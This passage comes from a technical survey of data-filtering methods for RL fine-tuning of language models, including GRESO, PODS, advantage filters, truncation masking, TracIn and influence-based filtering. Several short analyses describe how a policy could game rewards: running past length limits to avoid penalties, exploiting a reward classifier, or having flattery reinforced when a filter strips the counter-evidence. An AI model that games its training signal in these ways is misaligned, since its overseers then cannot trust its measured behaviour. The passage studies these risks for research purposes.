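Dynamic sampling produced the largest gain, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so eight points is about two and a half problems. The table has no error bars, and because the techniques were added cumulatively, dynamic sampling might have added a different amount on its own. The run with dynamic sampling also generated more responses per step. Comparing it with GRPO using a batch large enough to generate as many responses would show whether anything beyond the extra data mattered.

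The two papers differ on how much time the extra responses add. Yu and colleagues report that dynamic sampling barely affected total training time and that the model converged sooner because it needed fewer steps. They argue that a synchronized system spends much of its time waiting for the few longest responses, so extra prompts add little time. Zheng and colleagues found that the extra responses added substantial time. When 80% of groups have identical rewards, filling a batch takes about five times as many responses, and in their largest runs generation took 156 of 178 hours. Which finding applies depends on whether the hardware has spare capacity during generation.

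Later systems have adopted the method, including *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to produce very long reasoning. Like DAPO, UloRL omits the KL penalty, so neither system's setup carries over directly to RLHF.

### Skipping prompts before generation

Zheng and colleagues try to avoid generating the many responses that dynamic sampling throws away. They found that over 90% of the prompts whose responses all received the same reward in one pass through the training data had also done so in an earlier pass. But about 20% of the prompts that had once produced identical rewards later produced mixed ones, so permanently discarding such prompts would waste useful data.

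Their method, GRESO, skips a prompt with probability

$$1-p_e^{\,z}$$

where $z$ is the number of times in a row that the prompt has produced identical rewards, and $p_e$ controls how readily GRESO tries it again. With $p_e=0.5$, a prompt that has produced identical rewards three times in a row has an 87.5% chance of being skipped. GRESO keeps separate values of $p_e$ for prompts that are too easy and prompts that are too hard. It adjusts each by one percentage point per step, aiming for 8.3% of generated groups to be all right and 16.7% to be all wrong. It also generates smaller batches when only a few more mixed groups are needed.

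The table compares dynamic sampling with GRESO, in that order, on one of the two training sets. Accuracy is the average over six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy | Responses generated | Hours for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 → 48.5 | 7.6M → 3.3M | 52.6 → 37.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.0 → 60.5 | 2.4M → 1.6M | 101.9 → 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.8 → 57.5 | 13.1M → 6.3M | 178.0 → 88.3 |

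On the other training set, GRESO cut responses for the 7-billion-parameter model from 11.4 million to 3.4 million. Across all six comparisons, its accuracy ranged from 0.5 points lower to 0.6 points higher. GRESO therefore reduced computation with no clear change in quality. The response counts are less reliable than the hours, because Zheng and colleagues counted responses up to each run's best checkpoint, which they chose by its benchmark scores. The reductions are also relative to dynamic sampling, which takes more computation per step than ordinary GRPO.

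Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, offers better evidence of a gain in quality. The method, TSC, predicts which prompts will produce varied rewards and updates its predictions as the model learns. It chooses prompts by Thompson sampling, which draws at random from the current range of plausible estimates so that uncertain prompts still get tried. On a maths task, TSC removed 55–96% of same-reward groups. Compared with choosing prompts uniformly, it raised the accuracy gain from training by about 32% on that task and about 28% on a coding task.

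TSC achieved this without generating extra responses, and Koyluoglu tuned the learning rate separately for each method. As the budget grew, TSC kept improving after uniform sampling had stopped, so its advantage was not only speed. Selecting prompts once before training produced half to two thirds of TSC's gain.

Skipping prompts is riskier when failures are rare but serious. Suppose a policy responds unsafely to a prompt 1% of the time. A group of eight responses then contains both safe and unsafe ones about 7.7% of the time, and dynamic sampling would train on every such group. If GRESO skips the prompt 87.5% of the time, the policy gets a mixed group only about 1% of the times the prompt comes up. Skipping is a sensible way to save computation on maths problems, but in safety training it could remove most of the chances to correct the behavior.

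### Training on the most varied responses

PODS, the method in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, filters responses within each prompt instead of filtering whole prompts. Xu and colleagues designed it this way because GPUs can generate many more responses at once than they can train on. In their tests, the time per generated token fell by a factor of 21 as the batch grew from 8 to 512. Training needs far more memory, and on the same machines memory ran out above 32 responses per GPU. PODS therefore generates many responses but trains on only some of them.

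For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The policy generates $n$ responses, and the reward function scores them.
2. PODS sorts the responses by reward and selects the $m$ whose rewards have the greatest variance.
3. It computes GRPO advantages from those $m$ responses alone.
4. The policy trains on the selected responses, and PODS discards the rest.

The subset with the highest variance always consists of some of the highest rewards and some of the lowest. If a subset includes a response but leaves out another whose reward is further from the subset's mean on the same side, swapping the two cannot reduce the variance, and repeating such swaps leaves only responses from the two ends. PODS therefore has to check just $m+1$ subsets instead of every possible one, which would take far too long. Running totals of the rewards and their squares give each variance almost immediately. Sorting takes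 the most time, so the running time grows as $n\log n$.

For example, suppose six responses earn rewards of 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and PODS keeps four. If it takes zero, one, two, three or four from the top and the rest from the bottom, the variances are 0.69, 1.25, 1.69, 1.50 and 0.25. The variance is highest with two from each end, so PODS keeps 0, 1, 3 and 3.

When rewards are right-or-wrong and there are enough responses of each kind, PODS keeps equal numbers of right and wrong answers, with advantages of 1 and −1. The average update is then $\nabla p/(2p(1-p))$, so PODS maximizes half the log-odds of success. GRPO instead multiplies $\nabla p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A prompt at $p=0.1$ therefore gets 2.8 times the weight of a prompt at $p=0.5$ under PODS, and 1.7 times under GRPO. This is a direct calculation, not a published result. PODS thus changes how much each prompt counts, as well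 as reducing the compute needed for training.

Xu and colleagues measured how much sooner PODS reached 99% of GRPO's peak accuracy. The middle columns show how many responses per prompt each method generated and trained on.

| Model and task | GRPO | PODS | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, grade-school maths | 16 / 16 | 64 / 16 | 2.0× |
| Llama 3B, grade-school maths | 8 / 8 | 64 / 16 | 3.0× |
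| Qwen 3B, competition maths | 16 / 16 | 32 / 8 | 2.0× |
| Qwen 3B, chemistry | 16 / 16 | 64 / 16 | 1.8× |
| Qwen 3B, grade-school maths, eight GPUs | 512 / 512 | 512 / 128 | 1.7× |
| Qwen 7B, grade-school maths, eight GPUs | 512 / 512 | 512 / 128 | 1.7× |

The eight-GPU runs are the cleanest comparisons, because both methods generated the same number of responses. The largest speed-up came from the Llama run, where PODS also trained on twice as many responses as GRPO. PODS often reached a higher final accuracy, but in the first four settings the difference in the amount of data could explain this.

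Unlike most work on filtering, this study includes a random-drop control. On grade-school maths with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the greatest-variance rule beat random selection throughout training, so the choice of responses mattered as well as their number. The rule also beat keeping the highest-reward responses and choosing responses spaced evenly across the range of rewards. Its advantage held with little loss until PODS trained on four or fewer of 64 responses. Generating more than 128 responses per prompt gave worse results for the same training time.

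Xu and colleagues limit their claims to GRPO with checkable answers, not PPO or open-ended dialogue. Extreme scores from a learned reward model may be mistakes. In Zhou and colleagues' dialogue tests, the greatest-variance rule scored slightly below unfiltered GRPO. Even when exact rules set the rewards, variance may not reflect correctness. The PODS experiments also rewarded formatting, so a group of answers that were all wrong could still have varied rewards.

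### Filtering by the size of the advantage

In PPO, filtering out uninformative data means dropping samples whose advantage is close to zero. The clearest evidence on this comes from games and simulations, where the filter removes individual steps instead of whole episodes.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, filtered out steps with near-zero advantage while training a driving policy with PPO on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated traffic. As training went on, most of the data showed ordinary driving, such as following a straight road between junctions. The critic predicted the outcome of these steps accurately, so their advantages were near zero and they contributed almost nothing to the gradient. The filter dropped up to 80% of steps. They report that this made training much faster without reducing how much the policy learned from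 a given amount of driving.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) tested the filter more directly on an online strategy game. They compute advantages for the whole batch, normalize them, and keep the 25% of steps with the largest absolute values. They train both the policy and the critic only on those steps. The minibatch size stays the same, so each round takes a quarter as many gradient updates.

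Straka and colleagues compared keeping 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of steps, with five 24-hour runs for each. The filtered runs finished 150 to 250 Elo points ahead of the unfiltered ones, which corresponds to winning about 70–81% of games against them. But after the same amount of play, the filtered and unfiltered agents were about equally strong. The filter helped by shortening each round, which left time for more games, and not by making the data more instructive.

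In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a system for the board game Stratego only on moves with large estimated advantages. This made each round about 2.5 times faster and improved both learning from a given amount of play and final performance. They say the improvement needs further investigation. Fewer gradient steps per round may have suited the system better. A run that kept the same share of moves at random would test this, but neither this paper nor Straka and colleagues' comparison includes one.

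The savings will usually be smaller for language models. Straka and colleagues' filter cut gradient steps to a quarter and doubled the rounds completed in a day, which implies that updates had taken about two thirds of the time. In Ivison and colleagues' RLHF runs, where generation took nearly all the time, the same filter would have saved less than 4%. Dropping individual tokens from the loss would save even less than dropping whole responses, because the model still has to process those tokens as context for later ones.

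Filtering by advantage size is still much safer than filtering by reward when failures are rare. On a prompt that the policy answers safely 99% of the time, an exact critic gives successes an advantage of 0.01 and failures −0.99, so the filter would drop the successes and keep the failures. This preserves 99% of the expected gradient, which a reward filter would remove by dropping the failures. As with other filters, the critic should still train on all the responses.

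Mistakes by the reward model also produce large advantages, which weakens the criterion. Suppose the reward model badly misjudges 10 of the 512 responses in the buffer, and all 10 are among the 128 with the largest advantages. Keeping only those 128 raises the share of misjudged responses from 2% to 8%. An error that the critic has learned to predict produces a small advantage instead. If the policy flatters users in every response and the reward model always approves, the filter removes evidence of the flattery without stopping it.

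### Responses cut off at the length limit

Training systems limit how long a response can be, and a response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer. A checker then marks it wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. Yu and colleagues argue that these penalties add noise because they can train the policy away from sound reasoning. Masking the loss of cut-off responses, so that they have no effect on the update, raised their model's AIME score from 30 to 36 and made training more stable.

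As with the critic in *EasyPPO*, the effect of masking cut-off responses depends on whether the baseline includes them. Suppose two of eight responses are right, two are wrong and four are cut off. If the cut-off responses count as wrong in the group average, the right answers get advantages of 1.73 and all the others get −0.58. Masking the four cut-off responses then leaves advantages with a positive sum, which makes finishing in time more likely overall. If the code also leaves them out of the average, the remaining advantages are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the update does not generally push the policy to finish in time.

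In both cases, training lowers the probability of a response that finishes with a wrong answer but not of one that is cut off, so the policy can avoid the penalty by running past the length limit. Suppose it gets 40% of responses right and 40% wrong, and reaches the limit on the other 20%. If half the wrong answers become so long that they are cut off, accuracy among finished responses rises from 50% to 67% without the policy solving any more problems. Masking could therefore encourage rambling on hard questions. In RLHF, it would also leave a response unpenalized if it said something harmful before reaching the limit.

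Yu and colleagues later added a direct penalty for length, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to −1 at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. Adding it raised the AIME score from 38 to 41. Unlike masking, the penalty trains the policy to write shorter responses, but it also restores some of the penalty on long, sound reasoning. The results show that masking helped this model compared with a plain penalty, but not that it would help where few responses reach the limit, or where those that do are mostly repetitive or nonsensical.

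### Responses from an older policy

Responses go out of date even within a single round. DAPO takes 16 gradient steps per round, so the last step trains on responses from a policy 15 updates old. The gap can be much larger in systems that generate and train at the same time, because the machines generating responses may be using a policy that is several rounds old.

PPO's probability ratio corrects for out-of-date responses one token at a time, but small changes add up over a long response. If the current policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 0.2% more likely, the whole response becomes about 7.4 times as likely. Every token's ratio is 1.002, well inside the clipping limits, so clipping never takes effect.

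Clipping also leaves some penalties unlimited. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.001, the current one gives it 0.05, and its advantage is −0.58, then the ratio is 50. PPO does not clip this ratio because the token has become more likely despite its negative advantage. The token therefore affects the update as much as one with a ratio of 1 and an advantage of −29. A few such tokens can dominate an update, which is a reason to mask responses whose probabilities have changed too much.

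A mask of this kind introduces its own bias. If it removes failed responses but keeps equally old successes, it weakens the penalty for mistakes. If it removes both based on the total change in log-probability, it tends to remove long responses more often, because changes can accumulate over more tokens. Averaging the change over tokens avoids this but can hide a few extreme ratios.

Old responses are not always harmful. EFRame reuses stored responses with large advantages, and it did worse than ordinary GRPO when this reuse was removed. *Prompt replay* (2026) instead stores prompts that produced a strong learning signal and mixes them with new ones in later rounds. The current policy writes new responses to them each time, which takes more computation than reusing the old responses but avoids the noise they would add. Neither paper tests a mask for old responses, so neither shows when removing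 them would improve the final model.

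## Scoring each episode by its gradient

The filters described so far use a number already available for each response, such as its reward, advantage, length or age. A gradient-based filter instead estimates how training on the response would change the policy. It needs a target, which is a measure of the policy that training should improve, and a way to predict with little compute how one episode's update would change that target.

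### How TracIn estimates influence

The prediction usually comes from TracIn, a method that Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, developed for supervised learning. Let $f(\theta)$ be the target, with higher values better, and let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the training objective on episode $z$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta\,g(z)$, and a first-order expansion predicts the effect on the target:

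$$f(\theta+\eta\,g(z))-f(\theta)\approx\eta\,\nabla f(\theta)\cdot g(z)$$

The episode helps if the dot product is positive and harms if it is negative. TracIn sums this dot product over every step that uses the example. When a step uses a minibatch of $b$ examples, each example's contribution is calculated from its own gradient divided by $b$.

Suppose a policy has only two weights, both currently zero, and the target is $f=\theta_1+2\theta_2-\theta_1^2$. The target's gradient at that point is (1, 2). Episode A has the gradient (3, −1), so its dot product with the target's gradient is 3 − 2 = 1, and it counts as helpful under TracIn. Episode B has the gradient (−2, 0.5) and a dot product of −2 + 1 = −1, so it counts as harmful.

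These predictions hold only for small steps. With a learning rate of 0.01, training on A raises the target by 0.0091, close to the predicted 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.2, the predicted gain is 0.2, but the target falls by 0.16 because the squared term outweighs the linear term.

Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978. They also mislabeled 10% of the training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabeled images, compared with less than half for two earlier methods.

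The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but language-model training normally uses Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumptions behind the ideal version of TracIn unrealistic for this kind of reason. In the two-weight example, suppose recent gradients have typically had size 3 on the first weight and 0.5 on the second. Adam's step on episode A would then be roughly proportional to (1, −2), and the dot product would be −3 instead of 1, so an episode that helps under plain gradient descent can do harm under Adam.

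### Judging each record against the whole buffer

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied TracIn to PPO with iterative influence-based filtering (IIF). They developed IIF on games and simulations, where it scores individual steps, or records, and then adapted it to score whole language-model responses.

Supervised learning has a fixed set of test examples to use as a target, but PPO has nothing equivalent, because the policy generates its own data and keeps changing. IIF builds its target from the buffer itself:

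$$f(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat A_j\,\log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid s_j)$$

Here $a_j$ is the action that the policy took in state $s_j$, $\hat A_j$ is its estimated advantage, and $n$ is the number of records. The target rises when the policy makes better-than-expected actions more likely and worse-than-expected ones less likely. Each round then has four steps:

1. The policy fills the buffer, and PPO computes advantages as usual.
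2. IIF takes the dot product of each record's PPO gradient with the target's gradient.
3. It drops a share $p$ of the records with negative scores, starting with the most negative.
4. PPO trains on the remaining records, and the updated policy fills the next buffer.

The share $p$ applies only to the negative records. If 800 of 2,048 records have negative scores, $p=12.5\%$ removes 100 of them.

IIF computes all the scores at the round's starting weights. A full TracIn calculation would follow the weights through every gradient step (320 per round in the game experiments) and need an extra training pass. IIF also uses the ghost dot product, a technique that avoids storing a separate gradient for every record.

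Using the starting weights also makes the scores easy to interpret. Every probability ratio is 1 at that point, so clipping has no effect. Leaving aside the critic's loss and any rescaling of the advantages, record $i$ contributes the gradient $g_i=\hat A_i\nabla\log\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$, and the target's gradient is the average of these, $\bar g$. The score is therefore

$$I_i=g_i\cdot\bar g$$

IIF removes the records whose updates disagree most with the buffer's average update.

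Suppose the buffer contains episodes A and B, along with C, whose gradient is (1, 2), and D, whose gradient is (2, 0.5). The average gradient is (1, 0.5), and the scores are 2.5 for A, −1.75 for B, 2 for C and 2.25 for D. Dropping B changes the average to (2, 0.5), which is 84% longer than the old one but differs in direction by only about 13°.

So in this example, filtering acts largely like a higher learning rate. Hu and colleagues trained five of their six game agents with plain gradient descent, where a longer gradient means a larger step, up to a cap they set on the gradient's length. They did not compare IIF with plain PPO at a higher learning rate, a comparison that would show how much of the benefit comes from larger steps.

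### What the harmful records have in common

Hu and colleagues inspected the records with the most negative scores. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a 4×4 grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. In many of the lowest-scoring records, a move away from the goal had a positive advantage or a move towards it had a negative one. The pattern was the same in rounds 2, 5 and 10. In MiniGrid, where the agent must cross a room while seeing only part of it, the harmful records also included moves away from the goal that had positive advantages.

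They measured these errors in FrozenLake by estimating each action's true advantage as an average over many continuations of the game. Among the most harmful records, the advantage that PPO used often had the wrong sign and a large error. The product of PPO's advantage and the averaged estimate fell steadily from the most helpful records to the most harmful, going from agreement to strong disagreement.

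This follows from the formula for the score. Records of the same action in the same state have the same $\nabla\log\pi$, so their gradients differ only in the size and sign of the advantage. If nine such records have an advantage of 1 and the tenth has −1, the tenth record's gradient points in the opposite direction to the others, and it tends to get a negative score. FrozenLake has at most 64 combinations of square and move, so a buffer of 2,048 records contains each one at least 32 times on average. With so much repetition, the average gradient is a good guide to which advantages are wrong.

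A language model almost never writes the same response twice, so the evidence against a bad advantage has to come from different responses with similar gradients. Bad advantages are common in language-model training. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled many continuations from several points in a model's maths solutions to measure how the chance of success changed. PPO's critic predicted the direction of the change correctly 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, no better than guessing. In one response, the model falsely claimed that an equation had only one solution, which cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but the critic's prediction rose by about four points.

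With $\lambda=1$, such an error gives the mistaken step a larger advantage than the step after it, when it should get a smaller one, though both advantages may still have the correct sign. Wang and colleagues change the critic instead of filtering the data. Their critic adds up an adjustment for each token instead of making a fresh prediction at each one. With this critic, two Qwen3 models scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher on maths than with ordinary PPO. In a controlled test, though, the new critic predicted the right direction only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic trained with the same loss, so the gains may have another source too.

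A filter that drops a whole response because a few of its advantages are wrong also discards the correct ones. PPO's advantages can be positive for some tokens in a response and negative for others, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

### Why simpler rules fail

If harmful records have wrong advantages, a filter could detect those errors directly, without computing gradients. Hu and colleagues tried two such rules, which compare PPO's advantage with a second estimate computed from the buffer. The second estimate is the average return after taking an action in a state minus the average return from that state. Both rules apply only to records where the two estimates have opposite signs. One drops the records with the largest difference between the estimates, and the other drops those with the most negative product.

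In FrozenLake, both rules learned about as fast as IIF and reached a similar final return, well ahead of plain PPO. In MiniGrid, they did no better than plain PPO and sometimes worse.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the second estimate may be too noisy in MiniGrid, because few states occur more than once, or that the gradient may capture something about harmful records that the advantages miss. A rough count supports the first explanation. An 8×8 MiniGrid room has 36 squares inside its walls, four directions to face and seven actions, or about 1,000 combinations. A buffer of 2,048 records therefore contains each combination about twice on average. If a state occurs only once, the two averages are equal and the estimated advantage is zero, whatever the action was worth. States in language-model episodes almost never repeat, so the rules would need many new continuations from each point to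 work there.

Another simple approach is to sample surprising records more often. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) proposed this for algorithms that keep a large store of old experience. It measured surprise by the size of the temporal-difference error, the one-step prediction error written $\delta_t$ in PPO. Hu and colleagues adapted this to PPO by ranking records by the absolute value of the error and sampling each one with probability proportional to $1/\text{rank}^{0.6}$.

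This method learned nearly as fast as IIF in FrozenLake. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, it learned more slowly than plain PPO and its results varied more. A large error may mean that the step was informative or that the critic was wrong, and Hu and colleagues argue that PPO's small, fresh buffers make this noise worse.

The weighting is also very uneven. By direct calculation, with 2,048 records, the top-ranked record is 64 times as likely to be sampled as the middle one, and about 40 times as likely as under uniform sampling. The filter that Straka and colleagues used in their strategy game also favored large errors, but it weighted the 25% of steps it kept equally, so no single bad estimate could dominate an update.

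### Results in games and the share to drop

Hu and colleagues tested filtering on single rounds before applying it to every round. They removed all records with negative scores, retrained from the same starting weights and compared the result with training on the full buffer. Removing these records usually raised the return, while removing a similar number at random usually lowered it.

Over full training runs in six environments, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than plain PPO to reach the same performance. It matched PPO's best result in 29% to 72% less time and finished with a higher return in almost every environment. These results are averages over three runs.

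Dropping records at random did worse than plain PPO, so having less data or taking fewer steps does not explain IIF's gains. Most of the reward-based and advantage-based studies lack this control. It doesn't rule out larger steps as an explanation, because random dropping leaves the expected average gradient unchanged, while dropping records whose gradients oppose the average makes the average gradient larger.

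The best share to drop varied widely. The table gives the average reduction in the rounds IIF needed to reach a range of performance levels.

| Share of negative records dropped | FrozenLake | Acrobot | MiniGrid | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 23.5% | 29.2% | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| 25% | 30.5% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 33.7% | 36.7% | 67.0% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 32.7% | 35.0% | 75.4% | 8.9% |

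In LunarLander, dropping every negative record gave less than a third of the benefit of dropping 12.5% of them. In MiniGrid, dropping all of them gave the largest average saving, but dropping 12.5% was best for matching PPO's peak performance. Hu and colleagues used 12.5% in their main runs, and they conclude that complex tasks need less filtering. Across the experiments, dropping every negative record tended to make learning slower and less stable.

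They say this happens because the effect of removing several records together is not the sum of the effects of removing each one. In the two-weight example, the target is highest at $\theta_1=0.5$ when $\theta_2$ stays at zero. Suppose the records with positive scores would together move $\theta_1$ to 0.8, and those with negative scores would pull it back by 0.3. Training on all the records brings $\theta_1$ to 0.5, where the target is 0.25. Removing all the negative records brings it to 0.8, where the target is only 0.16. Each negative record looked harmful at the starting weights, but together they kept $\theta_1$ from overshooting 0.5.

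Hu and colleagues chose $p$ separately for each environment and reported the best results, which makes IIF look somewhat better than it would on a new task. This has less effect on the conclusion that filtering helped at all, since every setting in the table saved some rounds.

The scores may also be less useful late in training. In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues tracked which records most increased the probability of slowing down behind another car, a different target from the return. Early in training, these were records where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of the traffic. Later, they came mostly from similar traffic situations. As learning approached its limit, most scores were near zero and consisted mainly of noise. If scores for the return target behave the same way, filtering near the end of training would be close to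 random.

### The toxicity experiment

For language models, IIF scores a prompt and its complete response together. Hu and colleagues also changed the target, using only the advantage at the response's last token:

$$f_{\text{seq}}(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat A_{j,T}\,\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x_j)$$

The reward model's score arrives at that token, so this target emphasizes the score more than the KL penalties and critic errors at earlier tokens. Training with the original target, which uses every token's advantage, improved faster than plain PPO at first but ended at the same level. Training with the new target clearly beat both plain PPO and the original target.

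The last-token advantage can be misleading if the critic is good, because at the last token the critic has almost the whole response as input and can predict its score closely. If an insulting response scores −2 and the critic predicted −2.3, the advantage is 0.3, and making the insult more likely counts as progress under the target. A weak critic that predicts roughly the same value for every response would avoid this, because the advantage would then follow the score. So the target may have worked partly because the critic had learned little, and it would need retesting with a better one.

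Hu and colleagues trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model from 2021, to write less toxic text. Their set-up follows Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*. Each prompt was the first 10 to 15 tokens of a text from a dataset designed to provoke toxic continuations. The model wrote 30 more tokens, and the reward was a hate-speech classifier's raw score for the label "neutral". Training lasted 109 rounds, each with 256 episodes and four passes over the buffer, and was repeated with three random seeds.

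About half the episodes in each buffer had negative scores, and IIF dropped all of them. The table gives the average time per round in seconds.

| Part of the round | Plain PPO | IIF |
|---|---|---|
| Generating and scoring responses | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Forward passes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Computing influence scores | – | 2.2 |
| Updating the weights | 85.6 | 40.4 |
| Total | 88.2 | 45.3 |

IIF reached plain PPO's performance in 33% of the rounds, about 36 of the 109. Because each round was also shorter, this took 17% of the time. IIF then converged at a higher reward after 49% of the rounds and 25% of the time. The paper bases its claim of a fourfold speed-up on this last figure.

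The time saved per round depends heavily on this set-up. Responses were very short, and the code updated the weights after every episode, so plain PPO took 1,024 gradient steps per round and spent 97% of its time on them. In Ivison and colleagues' RLHF runs, where generation took nearly all the time, dropping half the buffer would save very little per round, and computing the scores would offset some of that saving. If IIF still needed only a third of the rounds, total time would fall to about a third rather than a sixth.

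For the language model, Hu and colleagues compared IIF with plain PPO and with their original target, but they describe random-drop runs only for the games. Dropping half the episodes at random would also halve the number of gradient steps, and fewer steps might have suited this model better. The original target also discarded episodes but didn't improve the final result, which is some evidence against that explanation. They also dropped every negative episode, the setting that often did poorly in the games, and report no tests of dropping a smaller share.

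They tested the trained models with a different dataset and a different toxicity detector. The prompts were 400 complete toxic comments, much longer than the training prompts, and the detector rated IIF's responses less toxic than plain PPO's. Using a separate detector is good practice because a policy can learn to exploit the classifier that supplies its reward. However, the model card for this detector, Alexandra Institute's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, describes it as a classifier of Danish text, trained on Danish social media posts. GPT-Neo writes mainly in English, so it is unclear what the test scores measured.

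The tutorial's results indicate how noisy a test of this size is. On 400 samples from the same dataset, plain PPO lowered GPT-Neo 2.7B's average toxicity, by the tutorial's own measure, from 0.188 to 0.092. The standard errors are about 0.016 and 0.011, so 400 samples are enough to detect a large improvement but not a small difference between two training methods. Hu and colleagues' three runs help with this, although their results are on a different scale.

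Lower toxicity is closer to alignment than a better score in LunarLander, but it is only one part of alignment. Hugging Face warns that toxicity classifiers have known biases and that reducing toxicity can make a model's output less varied. It recommends checking fairness and diversity before using such models. Hu and colleagues measured reward and toxicity, so a model that had become bland or repetitive could still have scored well on both.

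The fixed response length also avoided a bias that would arise in ordinary conversation, where lengths vary. According to *LearnAlign* (2025), longer responses tend to have smaller gradients, so ranking by the raw dot product can favor shorter ones. Dropping every negative episode mostly avoids this bias, because only the sign of the score matters. Dropping just the most negative episodes would remove short responses more often, because their scores tend to be larger in magnitude.

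### Using a noisy buffer as its own standard

IIF is circular because it looks for bad advantages by comparing each record with a target made from the same advantages. Hu and colleagues reply that individual records may be noisy, but their sum is fairly reliable. If PPO improves the policy by training on the buffer, the average gradient must point in a useful direction, and removing the records that oppose it should improve the policy further. The single-round tests support this argument, since removing low-scoring records usually improved the agent's subsequent return in the game.

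The argument works when errors are independent, but not when many records share the same error. Suppose a reward model overrates flattery. In a buffer of ten responses, seven push a weight that controls flattery up by 1 each, and three with accurate rewards push it down by 1 each, so the average push is 0.4. IIF gives the seven positive scores and the three negative scores. Dropping all the negatives raises the average push to 1, so the policy would learn the reward model's mistake two and a half times as strongly. In games, the reward is the true objective and most errors come from the critic or from chance, but in RLHF the reward itself can be wrong in the same way for many responses.

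IIF handles rare failures better than a filter on reward does. In the earlier example, the policy answers a prompt safely 99% of the time. With an accurate critic, training on an unsafe answer makes safe answers more likely, as training on the safe answers does. The two gradients point the same way, so IIF would keep the unsafe answer based on that prompt alone.

IIF compares each record with an average that includes the record itself. This adds $|g_i|^2/n$ to the record's score, a term that is always positive and is largest for records with extreme advantages. Pruthi and colleagues looked for this kind of large self-influence to find wrong labels, whereas in IIF it raises the record's score. The term matters little in FrozenLake, where dozens of similar records outweigh it, but it could matter more among 256 unrelated responses.

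With the last-token target, the same term can be negative, and it tends to be when an episode's advantage at the last token has the opposite sign to its advantages overall. IIF may therefore have dropped some episodes in the toxicity experiment because their own advantages were inconsistent, rather than because they conflicted with the rest of the buffer. Recomputing the scores with each episode left out of its own target would show how often this happened.

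Hu and colleagues' reply also depends on PPO making progress. They found that when plain PPO's performance dipped in round 9 of the driving simulation, the scores became unreliable, and removing the records scored as harmful made the policy worse. They say filtering still helps over a whole run as long as PPO's overall trend is upward. This means IIF can speed up training that already works but offers little protection when training starts to go wrong, which is when identifying harmful data would be most valuable.

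A target from outside the buffer would remove the circularity. *GradAlign* (2026) scores training problems against a small, trusted validation set, and Shu and colleagues use human-written solutions. Such a target requires extra data, and the quality of that data limits the quality of the filter. It also would not fix the other weakness of IIF's scores, that they cover only a single round. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) later removed groups of records in two robot simulations and retrained over two rounds. TracIn scores had correlations of only 0.055 and 0.138 with the actual effects.

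## Measuring an episode's effect over several rounds

The TracIn scores predicted little over two rounds partly because each score covers only the update for which it is computed. An episode also affects later updates, because it changes the weights they start from and the responses the policy samples next. If training on one buffer raises the share of responses that take a certain approach from 1% to 3%, the next buffer of 512 will contain about 15 of them instead of five. PPO then has three times as many examples from which to learn whether the approach works.

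These later effects can make a seemingly harmful record useful, much as the negative records in the earlier two-weight example kept $\theta_1$ from overshooting. Liu and colleagues found such cases in LunarLander by estimating the effect of removing single records over increasing numbers of rounds. Two records looked harmful at first but improved the policy in the long run. One-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

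### Removing one record and replaying the run

Liu and colleagues define a record's long-term effect as

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z)=f(\tilde\theta)-f(\theta)$$

LOO stands for leave-one-out. $\theta$ is the policy's final weights, and $\tilde\theta$ is what they would have been if one minibatch had left out record $z$ and training had continued from there, including the sampling of new data. The function $f$ is IIF's return target with its sign reversed, computed on data from the final policy, so a negative RL-LOO means that removing the record would have helped. If the advantages are exact and the change in the weights is small, RL-LOO is approximately the expected return with the record minus the expected return without it.

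Computing this directly would take a new training run for every record. Five rounds of Liu and colleagues' Ant task, which trains a simulated four-legged robot, produce 20,480 records. *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?* (2024) describes a similar leave-one-out procedure for agents with a replay buffer and says it requires a prohibitive amount of computation.

Their estimator, RL-IF, instead tracks $\Delta$, the difference between the weights without the record and the actual weights. Leaving $z$ out of a minibatch of $b$ records creates an initial difference of

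$$\Delta=\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(z)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell$ is the PPO loss. Each later gradient step changes it to

$$\Delta_{\text{new}}=\left(I-\frac{\eta}{b}H\right)\Delta+B\,\Delta_0,\qquad B=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x\nabla\ell(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(x)^\top$$

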